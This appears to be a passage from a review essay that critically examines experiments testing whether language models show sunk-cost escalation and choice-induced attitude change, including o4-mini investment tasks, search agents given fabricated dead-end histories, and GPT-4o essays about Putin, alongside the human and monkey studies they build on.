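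Bose suggests that pride, loss aversion and anticipated regret, which may drive the human effect, have no direct counterpart in a text-only task. As Bose acknowledges, a behavioral experiment cannot establish this. A model would abandon the project if it lacked these motives, but also if the choice were too easy.

### Responsibility for the first investment

Asking how much to invest gives an effect more room to show than asking whether to continue. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini a task adapted from a classic experiment on people. The model played a financial executive who studied ten years of company results and put $10 million of research money into either the consumer or the industrial products division. It then learned how that division had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two. In other runs, a predecessor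 had made the first investment.

People invest most in a failing division when they chose it themselves. After bad results, o4-mini gave the division funded first an average of $4.65 million when it had made that choice itself and $5.18 million when a predecessor had. After good results, the averages were $14.41 million and $14.19 million. The model could easily have given the failing division more, so these results are better evidence against a human-like effect than if it had given that division nothing in both cases.

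The gap of about half a million dollars is harder to interpret. In the responsible runs, o4-mini chose the division itself, while in the others the researchers assigned the predecessor's division at random. If o4-mini nearly always chose consumer products, nearly all of the responsible runs would involve that division, compared with only half of the others. Any difference in how promising the two divisions looked could then be mistaken for an effect of responsibility. The researchers could remove this problem by giving each predecessor the choice that o4-mini had made in a matching responsible run.

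The two roles also came with different pressures, either of which could encourage a change of course. The responsible executive's job depended on sound judgment, while the newcomer had been hired because management was unhappy with earlier research decisions. Because $10 million had already been spent in both conditions, the comparison tests the effect of responsibility for the spending, not the effect of the spending itself. A test of sunk cost would need a third group that saw the same results for both divisions but had no earlier investment.

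In a second study, o4-mini advised a vice president who had made the first investment. When the vice president wanted to put more money into a failing division, the model did not support escalation in any of 500 runs. The other results are unclear because Barkett and colleagues describe the same percentages as both support for the vice president's plan and support for escalation.

The paper is more likely to be cited for the high rates in two further studies. In one, two AI agents exchanged messages before dividing the money. They escalated in 99.2% of runs when they decided as equals and in 46.2% when one decided and the other only advised. Every pair had made the first investment and seen it go badly, so the study has no baseline of pairs that had not invested. The published averages also conflict. The paper lists the share of money going to consumer products as 46% in one condition and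 99% in the other, but as 49% overall. The groups were almost equal in size, so the overall figure should be about 73%.

In the other study, o4-mini played a finance executive who had spent over two decades championing a division that was now declining. The executive was going through a divorce, had a child's college tuition to pay and held stock options tied to the division. On average, the model gave the division 68.95% of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues treat anything above an even split as evidence of escalation.

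An even split is the wrong comparison, because nobody knows how o4-mini would have divided the money without the executive's history. The scenario also fails the norm check, because the stock options give the executive a financial reason to support the division in the future, whatever happened in the past. The prompt asked the model to weigh the decision as a leader "confronting sunk costs", which comes close to telling it what the experiment tests.

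The 2,000 runs also provide less evidence than one would expect from so many. The lower quartile and the median were both 64.61%, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60%, so at least half of the answers were one of these two values. An allocation of 64.61% is $32.305 million, an oddly precise amount to choose hundreds of times, so it would be worth checking how the software extracted the numbers.

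### A game of changing offers

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) tested persistence over many decisions instead of one or two. They adapted a game designed for people, from Holton, Grohn and colleagues' *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (2024). The player fills fishing nets with crabs, octopuses or fish and earns a point for each full net. Every turn brings a new offer of each animal, but a net can hold only one kind, so switching kinds empties it.

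Suppose a net holds 100 animals and already contains 60 crabs. If crabs come at 5 per turn, the net will take eight more turns to fill. If octopuses come at 20 per turn, throwing the crabs away and starting again with octopuses takes five turns. At 10 octopuses per turn, starting again takes ten turns, so the player should stay with crabs. In the real game the offers drift and sometimes jump, so Holton and colleagues used a program that simulated future offers to estimate which choice was better.

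They measured persistence by an indifference point, which is how large the calculated advantage of switching must be before a player is as likely to switch as to stay. The ideal is zero, and a positive value means staying too long. Molinaro and colleagues ran each model 40 times:

| | Indifference point | Nets filled | Best alternative chosen when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
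| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the table because it switched in only 10 of its 40 runs, and only once in each. At the other extreme, Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to predict human behavior, gave up too soon.

Gemini and Qwen3 had indifference points close to the human one, but that doesn't necessarily mean they share the human bias. Qwen3 also chose worse alternatives than people did, and Molinaro and colleagues think it may have persisted because it played poorly in general. Gemini resembled people on all three measures, but it might have learned to do so from the human data, which were public.

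The game also doesn't isolate sunk cost. The crabs in the net are past work, but they still have future value because they bring the next point closer. A player who overestimates that value will stay too long, even if they don't care about the effort already spent. A model that repeats its last choice will also stay too long, even when the net is nearly empty. Repetition could explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior. It was also common in Molinaro and colleagues' main experiment, where most models settled on a single solution or performed poorly.

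Testing whether persistence grows as the net fills is one way to tell these explanations apart. It did grow in people, even after Holton and colleagues accounted for the real value of the progress. Molinaro and colleagues' three measures do not test this in the models. Growing persistence would be evidence against simple repetition, but a player could be responding to how close the goal is rather than to how much work has gone into it.

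Holton and colleagues explain even the human result by attention, so it may not come from a reluctance to waste effort. In a separate memory test, people were better at locating the symbol of the animal they were collecting, and those with the largest advantage persisted most. As a net filled, tempting alternatives lost influence on people's choices faster than a collapse in the current offer did. Among patients with brain damage, those with damage to a region at the front of the brain that tracks progress toward a goal persisted less and scored better.

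A small change would bring the game closer to a test of sunk cost. Some runs could give the model 60 crabs at the start, while others could make it collect them first. If both then offered the same choices with the same number of turns left, the past work would be the only planned difference.

### Ten searches down the wrong path

Xiao and Yu come closest to holding the future constant. In the sunk cost part of *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, they gave a model a record of earlier searches, then let it continue. As in their work on the order of search results, the documents described invented people and events.

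In one of these worlds, the question is which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The answer is Cobalt Laboratories, and four documents contain the facts needed to reach it. The curator came from the Halcyon Observatory delegation. Dagny Hollman led that delegation and served as curator. She left the observatory in 1951 to start an organization in Harrowgate, and Cobalt Laboratories opened there that year with Hollman as founding director. Another trail leads from the organizing committee through Ilsa Kalvane to the company Meridian Analytics, which is unrelated to the answer.

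Xiao and Yu compared three starting points. In the first, the model received only the question. In the second, its context window also held ten fabricated searches along the dead-end trail, such as a search for Kalvane's biography, written as if the model had made them. The third used a neutral history instead, which also had ten searches with three results each and was nearly the same length, but its documents were irrelevant to both trails. The model then had 12 tool calls of its own, not counting the fabricated searches.

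A "switch" meant that at least one of the model's own searches returned mostly documents from the productive trail. The comparisons used between 194 and 200 worlds per model:

| | No history | Neutral history | Dead-end history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 100% | 87% | 23.5% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 100% | 82.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 85.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
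| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 100% | 96.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If p₀, p_N and p_D are the switch rates with no history, a neutral history and a dead-end history, the total drop divides into two parts:

p₀ − p_D = (p₀ − p_N) + (p_N − p_D)

Qwen3-Next's 76.5-point drop consists of 13 points from adding any history and 63.5 from the history's dead-end content. The dead-end content caused smaller drops of 3.6 to 17.4 points in seven other models and none in MiniMax. Xiao and Yu could not run this comparison on Claude Fable 5 because its safety system blocks fabricated tool records.

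The other models' perfect scores with a neutral history do not prove that extra text has no effect on them. The search may have been easy enough for them that they could be slightly distracted and still score 100%. On a harder search, added context might lower their scores too.

The neutral history is still a valuable matched control. Xiao and Yu gave every model both histories in the same worlds, so a model's past choices could not have determined which history it received. The experiment therefore avoids the selection problem that Ott and colleagues found in Restaurant Row, and the contents of the dead-end history caused the drop in switching.

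The past effort may not be the cause, however, because both histories record ten searches. Only the dead-end searches supply names to look up next and a company that could be mistaken for the answer. A model could pursue these leads without any reluctance to waste ten searches, either because Kalvane is the most prominent name in its context window or because it wrongly believes that she was the curator.

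The prompt also encouraged staying on the dead-end trail. Both histories ended with an instruction to "continue your investigation from where you left off", which points toward Kalvane and Meridian Analytics after the dead-end history but gives no clear line of investigation to continue after the neutral one. A model that stays on the dead-end trail may simply be following the instruction.

Xiao and Yu also tried fabricated histories of two and five searches, and Qwen3-Next's switching dropped sharply after only two. Two searches are a small investment, but they are enough to introduce Kalvane's name. This fits the idea that the content of the history matters more than the effort, though a sunk cost effect could also appear early and then level off.

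The definition of a switch is also a problem, because a model with no history has nothing to switch from. The measure therefore records whether the model ever finds the productive trail. A model that reads the dead-end history and immediately answers "Meridian Analytics" has stopped investing, as has one that gives up, but neither counts as having switched. Counting further searches on the dead-end trail, early answers and abandoned searches separately would show how much of the drop was due to persistence.

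The neutral history may also make a switch easier to record. It contains nothing about the Norwick Trials, so the model has to start by searching for words from the question, which may bring up the productive documents. In the dead-end history, the first fabricated search has already listed a document on the Halcyon Observatory delegation, which the model could open without searching again. The model would still need to find out more about Hollman, so having that document listed probably delays switches more often than it prevents them.

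### Whose work it was

If people persist partly to justify their own decisions, they should persist less with someone else's project, as the students did in the airline story. Xiao and Yu tested for a similar effect by presenting the dead-end searches as notes, which some prompts described as work "you have done so far" and others as the work of a previous assistant.

None of the ten models showed a detectable difference in how often it switched after its own work compared with another assistant's, and for eight of them the results ruled out a gap of more than 5 points. Qwen3-Next switched 8 points less often after another assistant's work, the opposite of what self-justification predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

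This is some evidence against a human-like concern with one's own past decisions. It would be stronger if the models had switched less often. Three models had a difference of exactly zero, so they may have switched in nearly every world under both descriptions, just as gpt-oss-120B probably abandoned nearly every project. The label "your work" was also only a claim in the prompt, since the model had not made the searches and the notes did not look like its usual record of tool calls.

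Xiao and Yu therefore ran an exploratory version in which the models did the work themselves. The search tool favored documents from the dead-end trail for the first five searches, then worked normally. Those five searches used up part of the same budget of 12 calls, so the past investment was real.

Letting the models choose when to stop brought back the selection problem. Only 25 of Qwen3-Next's 200 runs (12.5%) lasted long enough to reach a normal search, compared with 99.5% of Claude Opus 5's. Qwen3-Next switched in 24 of those 25 runs, so its switch rate was 96% among the runs that reached the search and 12% among all 200. The 96% rate leaves out the runs that stopped early, in which the model may have been most convinced by the dead end. The 12% rate counts those runs as failures to switch, although the model never had a fair chance to switch in them.

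### The same history at a different cost

None of these experiments changes only the past cost. Bose came close by adding or removing a sentence about earlier spending, but the choice was probably too easy. Xiao and Yu found a task in which a model's past affects its behavior, but they changed the content of that past. A test combining the two approaches would keep the dead-end history word for word and change only what the searches cost.

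The ten searches would have been free in one version of the prompt and would have cost an unrecoverable $5,000 in another. A third version would keep them free but mention $5,000 as the archive's yearly insurance bill, in case the model reacts to any large sum. All three would leave the same number of calls. The prompt would also explain that a lottery set the price after the searches were finished, because otherwise the model might reasonably treat a high price as a sign that the search was thorough or promising.

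Researchers should make the choice close, so that past cost could move it in either direction. They could ask the model to pick between the Kalvane trail and a new one, each with a stated chance of success, instead of telling it to continue. They would adjust those chances for each model until it chose the Kalvane trail in about half of the runs with free searches.

Suppose a model is indifferent between the two trails when each has a 50% chance of success and the earlier searches were free. If the searches cost $5,000 and the model is now indifferent when the Kalvane trail has only a 42% chance, it is accepting an 8-point lower chance of success because of money already spent. Researchers could compare that figure between models and with people, which they cannot do with switch rates that depend on task difficulty.

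The rival explanations predict different results. A model that follows names in its context window should choose the same way in all three versions, since the names are identical. A model that reacts to large numbers should also respond to the insurance bill. Only a sunk cost effect predicts that the model will persist more when the $5,000 paid for the searches but not otherwise. To test these predictions, researchers would need many invented worlds, with prompts that never mention sunk costs.

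A model can also do the searching itself without bringing back the selection problem. Researchers would let it follow the dead-end trail, then copy the whole record and add a different price to each copy. Runs that ended early would be missing equally from every condition, because the conditions would differ only after the copying. The result would apply only to runs that reached that stage.

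## Whether a model changes its attitude because it chose to act

In 1957, the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their acts conflict with their attitudes, and that they often relieve it by changing the attitude. One of his examples was a smoker who hears that smoking is dangerous. Quitting would resolve the conflict, but many smokers find fault with the evidence instead.

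Psychologists test the theory mainly in two ways. In the free-choice test, people rate several items, choose between two of them and rate them all again. They tend to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected one lower. In the induced compliance test, an experimenter gets people to argue for something they oppose, and their attitude tends to move toward what they argued. It moves further if they think they volunteered, and it may not move at all if they had to do it. Volunteers have to reconcile the act with their beliefs because they can't attribute it to an order.

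Neither the free-choice test nor the induced-compliance test measures discomfort. In a rival to dissonance theory, Daryl Bem proposed that people work out their attitudes partly by noticing what they have done, much as an observer would. Both theories predict that attitudes will follow choices. A shift that depends on choice is therefore a response pattern, and calling it dissonance adds a claim about its cause. Researchers have looked for the pattern in monkeys with the free-choice test and in GPT-4o with induced compliance.

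### Monkeys and rejected candy

Egan, Bloom and Santos (2010), in *Choice-induced preferences in the absence of choice*, describe a study they published in 2007. They gave children and monkeys three items that earlier testing suggested they liked equally. Each subject chose between two of the items, then between the rejected one and the third. Most took the third, as if rejecting an item had lowered its value. Some theories hold that people change their preferences to protect their self-image. Egan and colleagues took the result as evidence that such changes don't require an elaborate self-image, since monkeys and young children probably lack one.

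The economist M. Keith Chen objected that the monkeys may not have changed their preferences at all. Suppose the items are red, blue and green, and a monkey takes red over blue. There are six ways to rank three colors, and three of them put red above blue:

| Order of preference | Choice between blue and green |
|---|---|
| Red, blue, green | Blue |
| Red, green, blue | Green |
| Green, red, blue | Green |

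If all orders of preference are equally common, a monkey that rejected blue in its first choice will prefer green to blue two times in three. The first choice revealed something about a preference the monkey already had.

A condition in which the experimenter hands over red or blue at random doesn't remove this problem. The monkey's preferences don't affect which color it gets, so it should take green over the withheld color half the time. The experimenter would find a gap between two-thirds and one-half, and could easily credit it to the act of choosing.

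The two-in-three figure assumes that monkeys always follow their preferences. If a monkey instead picks the color it prefers with probability q, independently each time, then

P(green) = 1/2 + (2q − 1)²/6

This gives 67% when q is 1, 56% when q is 0.8, and less than 51% when q is 0.6. So the slight preferences that earlier testing would most easily miss produce almost no false effect. Strong preferences that change from day to day could still produce one, because a monkey that wants red all afternoon might seem indifferent on average across days.

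Egan and colleagues answered Chen with experiments in which preference could not guide the first choice. They showed 96 four-year-olds three toys that differed only in color, then hid two in one stocking and one in another. Half the children reached into the stocking with two toys without looking and picked one. For the other half, the experimenter moved one of the two toys toward the opening and told the child to take it. A second experimenter, who did not know which stocking had held two toys, then let the child choose between the two remaining toys. Of the 48 children who had picked blindly, 32 took the toy from the other stocking, compared with 17 of the 48 who had been told which toy to take.

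The 32 children are exactly two-thirds of their group, the share that Chen's argument predicts, but his explanation cannot apply because the children could not see the colors. The gap between the groups probably exaggerates the effect of choosing, because nearly half of it came from children without a choice, who tended to want the toy that the experimenter had not given them. Egan and colleagues suggest that these children may have resented having no choice.

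In the monkey version, an experimenter pretended to hide two candies of different colors in a box of wood shavings but left only one there. The monkey searched the box and found that candy, and the experimenter then seemed to take the other one out. In the comparison condition, the experimenter openly hid one candy and kept the other. Seven capuchins then made ten choices between the color they had not received and a new color. They took the new color 60% of the time after the apparent choice and 49% of the time in the comparison condition.

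Chen's objection does not apply here either, because the experimenter decided beforehand which candy a monkey would find. The result is weak for other reasons. The reported p-value of 0.03 for the difference corresponds to a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on seven monkeys would give about 0.065. In the apparent choice, the monkey also looked for a candy and did not find it, which might lower the candy's value to the monkey even if the monkey had no sense of having chosen.

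### The free-choice test in people

Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, extended the objection to the standard human experiment. Suppose Jane and John each rank 15 posters and agree on which are 7th and 9th. Offered a choice between those two, Jane takes the 7th and John takes the 9th. John's ranking probably overstated how much he preferred the 7th. So when they rank the posters again, John is more likely than Jane to move the 9th poster above the 7th, even if neither has changed their mind.

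Researchers measure the spread, which is how far the chosen item rises plus how far the rejected item falls, so when John corrects his own ranking, he seems to have grown fonder of what he chose. Some researchers try to avoid this by adding a control group that never chooses. They usually drop people like John, about a quarter of those who choose, but they cannot drop the equivalent people from the control group because nobody knows what they would have chosen.

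Chen and Risen tested this by having people complete both rankings before they chose. The spread still appeared, although the choice could not have caused it.

Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that the free-choice test always produces a positive spread, even when preferences never change. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) found that the proof was wrong. It presents a model that satisfies Chen and Risen's assumptions but can produce a negative spread.

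A simpler example illustrates why. Let D be the gap between someone's first ratings of two items and d the true gap, both measured in favor of the item with the higher first rating. Let q be the probability of choosing that item. If the second ratings are accurate on average and preferences stay fixed, then

expected spread = q(d − D) + (1 − q)(D − d) = (2q − 1)(d − D)

| Gap in first ratings (D) | True gap (d) | Probability of choosing the item (q) | Expected spread |
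|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 75% | +1 |
| 2 | 3 | 75% | +0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 75% | −0.5 |

In the last row, the first ratings exaggerated the preference, so the gap shrinks when the person rates the items again. When the first ratings are equal, the spread is positive if choices tend to follow preferences, and Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove that Chen and Risen's claim does hold in that case.

They conclude that the test is flawed but that decades of positive results remain informative, because the flaw does not always bias results in the same direction. That is a little generous, since experimenters often use pairs with equal first ratings, and for those pairs it always does. The correction also does not help the 2007 monkey study, because Chen's argument about that study counts the possible orders and does not rely on the faulty proof.

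Better experiments have largely settled that choosing changes people's preferences. In some, participants only believed that they had chosen an item, as the capuchins did. In others, researchers picked an item at random and paired it with something unpopular, so that almost everyone would choose it. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoided the flaw, with 2,191 participants. The average effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no evidence that unpublished failures explained it. These studies do not establish that discomfort causes the change.

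### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, tried induced compliance on GPT-4o. They asked it for an essay of about 600 words arguing that Vladimir Putin was a good or a bad leader. They told it that it could "freely choose" which to write, but that they already had several essays of one kind and needed the other. Then, for what they called an unrelated task, they asked it to rate Putin's leadership, effect on Russia, economic policies and vision on seven-point scales. They told it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions". They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that no answer could influence another.

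In the first study, of 150 conversations, the ratings followed the essays. The second study had 900 conversations and added an order. In half of them, the prompt told GPT-4o that it must write a particular essay and ended with a sentence beginning "I insist". A third of the conversations asked for an essay on the normal distribution, a topic in statistics, to provide a baseline. The table gives the average rating of Putin in standard deviations above or below the overall average:

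| | Ordered to write | Nominally free to choose |
|---|---|---|
| After an essay for Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| After an unrelated essay | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| After an essay against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between essays for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| The same gap as an effect size (d) | 3.23 | 4.18 |

About three-quarters of the gap appeared even when GPT-4o was given no choice, a condition in which people's attitudes usually change little. Giving it a nominal choice widened the gap by 0.56 standard deviations.

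Effect sizes of 3 or 4 are far larger than any in the human studies, but the two are hard to compare because repeated runs of one model vary less than people do. The shift was also large on the original scales. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher and his effect on Russia two points higher after choosing the favorable essay than after choosing the unfavorable one.

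These figures come from the January 2025 preprint, which has "cognitive consistency" in its title. Lehr and colleagues changed this to "cognitive dissonance" in the version they published that May, but their abstract still describes attitude changes that mimic the human effect and leaves the mechanism open.

Chen's objection does not apply to this experiment, because it concerns studies that sort subjects by what they chose, and Lehr and colleagues sorted conversations by which essay they had requested. GPT-4o seems to have complied almost every time. Claude 3.5 estimated how highly the writer of each nominally chosen essay rated Putin, and the average was 6.55 out of 7 for essays that were supposed to favor him and 1.19 for the others. Choices that always match the request reveal nothing about the chooser's earlier opinion. Refusals could still introduce selection, because the researchers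 discarded those conversations and ran them again, but they describe refusals as rare.

### What context can explain

Lehr and colleagues considered a simpler explanation, that 600 words of praise for Putin in the context window should make later praise more likely. They call this a context window effect and accept that it could explain much of the shift. But the praise is there whether or not GPT-4o chose to write it, so they argue that context cannot explain why the shift was larger when GPT-4o had a choice. Dolan (2025) reports in *ChatGPT mimics human cognitive dissonance in psychological experiments, study finds* that Lehr had expected to find only the context window effect.

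The argument requires the essays to be alike in both conditions. Claude's ratings of them differed slightly. For example, the essays for Putin were rated slightly more positive when GPT-4o had a nominal choice. Adjusting for these ratings reduced the effect of choice by only about 6%, from 0.56 to 0.53. The tone of the prompts doesn't explain the effect either. The order to write a favorable essay used more favorable words than the offer of a choice, so a simple carryover of tone should have made the shift larger under orders.

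However, the order was not a matched control, because the prompts differed in more than choice. Only the choice prompt mentioned that the researchers were short of one kind of essay, and only the order included "I insist". In one pilot study, a milder prompt told GPT-4o that it had been randomly assigned to an essay. With about 20 conversations per condition, the gap between essays for and against Putin was 1.25 after an order, 1.64 after random assignment and 2.15 after a nominal choice. Replacing the order with random assignment, which also offered no choice, therefore closed about 40% of the difference between the order and the nominal choice. The remaining difference was still statistically significant, but it needs to be tested in a larger sample.

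GPT-4o may also have learned from human writing that people who volunteer to praise a leader usually like him more than people who have to. If it continues the conversation as such a volunteer would, it should give more extreme ratings after a free choice. This explanation relies entirely on the context window and doesn't require discomfort. It resembles Bem's theory, with the model in the position of the observer. Lehr and colleagues might not object, since they think the effect is most likely "a kind of emergent mimicry".

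They go further and conclude that GPT-4o has a functional analog of the human self. They reason that an agent's choice can matter only if there is an agent for it to matter to, at least as a point of reference. Egan and colleagues studied monkeys and four-year-olds and concluded nearly the opposite, that choice can change preferences without much of a self-concept. If so, a choice effect is poor evidence of an elaborate self in GPT-4o, as it is in a child. It could still indicate something more modest, such as a tendency to treat text labeled as the model's own differently from other text.

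Contamination may also explain the result. Induced compliance is a standard topic in introductory psychology courses, and Lehr and colleagues offered the choice in the same way as the usual human procedure. GPT-4o could have matched the procedure to descriptions in its training data and produced the textbook result, much as gpt-oss-120B followed the group when Bose's prompts named the conformity experiment. Lehr and colleagues did not name their experiment in the prompts, which makes contamination less likely but does not rule it out.

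The pilot studies suggest that the choice effect depends heavily on wording. In the first two, choice clearly amplified only the effect of negative essays. The third was inconclusive, and choice had no significant effect in the fourth, which was about the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Lehr and colleagues then added a question asking GPT-4o to agree that it had, or had not, chosen freely, and reported an effect in four of the next five pilots. The Harvard Gazette mentions replications with Xi and the Egyptian president Abdel Fattah El-Sisi. In the preprint, those are pilots with at most 20 conversations per condition. Choice had a significant effect for these two leaders only when the prompt included the extra question.

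When the researchers used OpenAI's developer interface instead of the ChatGPT website and asked GPT-4o whether it had had a choice, it often said no, which was arguably correct. The main study left this question out. Its preregistration prevented the researchers from changing the analysis to suit the results, but they had already used the pilots to find a wording that worked. The 900 conversations are therefore strong evidence about one way of offering a choice and one way of refusing it, on one subject.

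### Essays the model did not write

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) tested whether GPT-4o had to write the essay itself for its ratings of Putin to change. They repeated the first study three times, and in some conversations the user's message supplied the essay. The first repetition used the ChatGPT website, the second used the developer interface, and the third put the whole exchange into a single message with labels for who had written what. In all three, the ratings shifted in the direction of the essay, whoever had written it.

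This is good evidence that the shift does not require writing the essay. If reading an essay is enough, the shift alone is no reason to think that GPT-4o was reconciling its attitude with its own act. But the first study offered a choice in every condition, so repeating it could not test whether choice makes the shift larger. Lehr and colleagues base their case mainly on that effect of choice, and they had already conceded that context might produce a shift without it.

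Cummins and colleagues also argue that context is not a rival to any other explanation of the choice effect, because everything a model does in a conversation depends on its context window. The offer of a choice is itself part of the context, and small changes in prompts often have large and unexpected effects. This is a fair reply to the claim that context cannot explain the choice effect, but it doesn't explain why the ratings changed in the direction that dissonance theory predicts, for both kinds of essay.

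Chat software marks who wrote each message, so a model can learn to treat its own text differently from the user's. Their further argument, that a model does not meaningfully distinguish the two because both end up in the same context window, therefore does not follow. Whether a model does distinguish them in a given task has to be tested experimentally. In Xiao and Yu's search task, for example, calling the earlier work the model's own made no detectable difference.

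In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) deny that they treated GPT-4o as human. They say they had claimed only mimicry and had ruled out any conclusion about sentience. They also present new data that they believe invalidate the evidence against them. To answer the objection fully, such data would need to show that choice enlarges the attitude shift when GPT-4o wrote the essay but not when someone else did.

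Each comparison in the dispute bears on a different claim:

| Comparison | Claim it tests |
|---|---|
| Essay about Putin or about statistics | The essay's content shifts later ratings |
| Essay by GPT-4o or by the user | The shift depends on having written the essay |
| Offer of a choice or an order | The shift is larger after a nominal choice |
| Results with and without adjustment for essay quality | Better essays explain the effect of choice |

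None of them tests for discomfort, which is what distinguishes dissonance from Bem's theory and from mimicry.

### What would settle the dispute

Lehr told Dolan that he did not know whether other models would show the choice effect. Some later work on "cognitive dissonance" in models does not address that question. *Confident but Conflicted* (Lerman, 2026) uses the term for a conflict between a model's beliefs and new evidence. Lerman tested how easily four models could be persuaded about 12 health claims, which involves no choice to act.

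*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) used language models to simulate people in classic experiments, including the free-choice test and an induced compliance test in which participants describe a boring task as interesting. Some of the simulated people followed instructions based on psychological theories of attitude change. A minimal version without those instructions showed no attitude change in any condition. This counts against the idea that language models change their attitudes as humans do by default, though a model playing a character may behave differently from GPT-4o answering as itself.

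A free-choice test on models would have to deal with Chen's objection, because a model's first answer reveals what it already favored. Researchers can do this by hiding the first answer from the model, which is impossible with people. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) used this method in some runs of an experiment in which models answered a question, received advice and answered again. The models grew more confident in answers they had given and stuck to them despite contrary evidence. Comparing runs with the first answer visible to runs with it hidden separates the effect of seeing a choice from the preference that produced it.

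The same freedom to edit a conversation would help with induced compliance. Researchers could insert identical essays into every condition, so that essay quality could not differ. Half the conversations would present the essay as the model's own and half as another writer's. Within each half, the request would say either that the writer could decide which side to argue or that a lottery would decide, in otherwise identical words. The explanations then make different predictions:

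| Explanation | Model's own essay | Another writer's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Only the essay's content matters | No effect of choice | No effect of choice |
| Any freely chosen essay is more persuasive | Larger shift with choice | Larger shift with choice |
| The model ties its own choices to its own attitudes | Larger shift with choice | No effect of choice |

The result in the last row would support Lehr and colleagues' more modest claim, that GPT-4o treats its own choices as special. Researchers would need to find it with many wordings, subjects and models.

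Dissonance also requires a conflict between the essay and the writer's existing opinion, and the experiment on Putin did not clearly create one. Compared with the unrelated essay, choice raised ratings by an extra 0.29 standard deviations after favorable essays and lowered them by an extra 0.27 after unfavorable ones. If GPT-4o had started with a firm opinion of Putin, one of those essays would have matched that opinion and caused no dissonance. After an unrelated essay, GPT-4o rated his leadership almost exactly at the scale's midpoint in one pilot and his vision close to 6 out of 7 in another.

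A better essay topic would be one on which the model holds a strong and stable opinion. Dissonance theory predicts that choice would then affect the model's attitude mainly when the essay argues against that opinion. If choice had just as much effect when the essay agreed with the model, the better explanation would be that the model generally tends to follow whatever the conversation presents as chosen.
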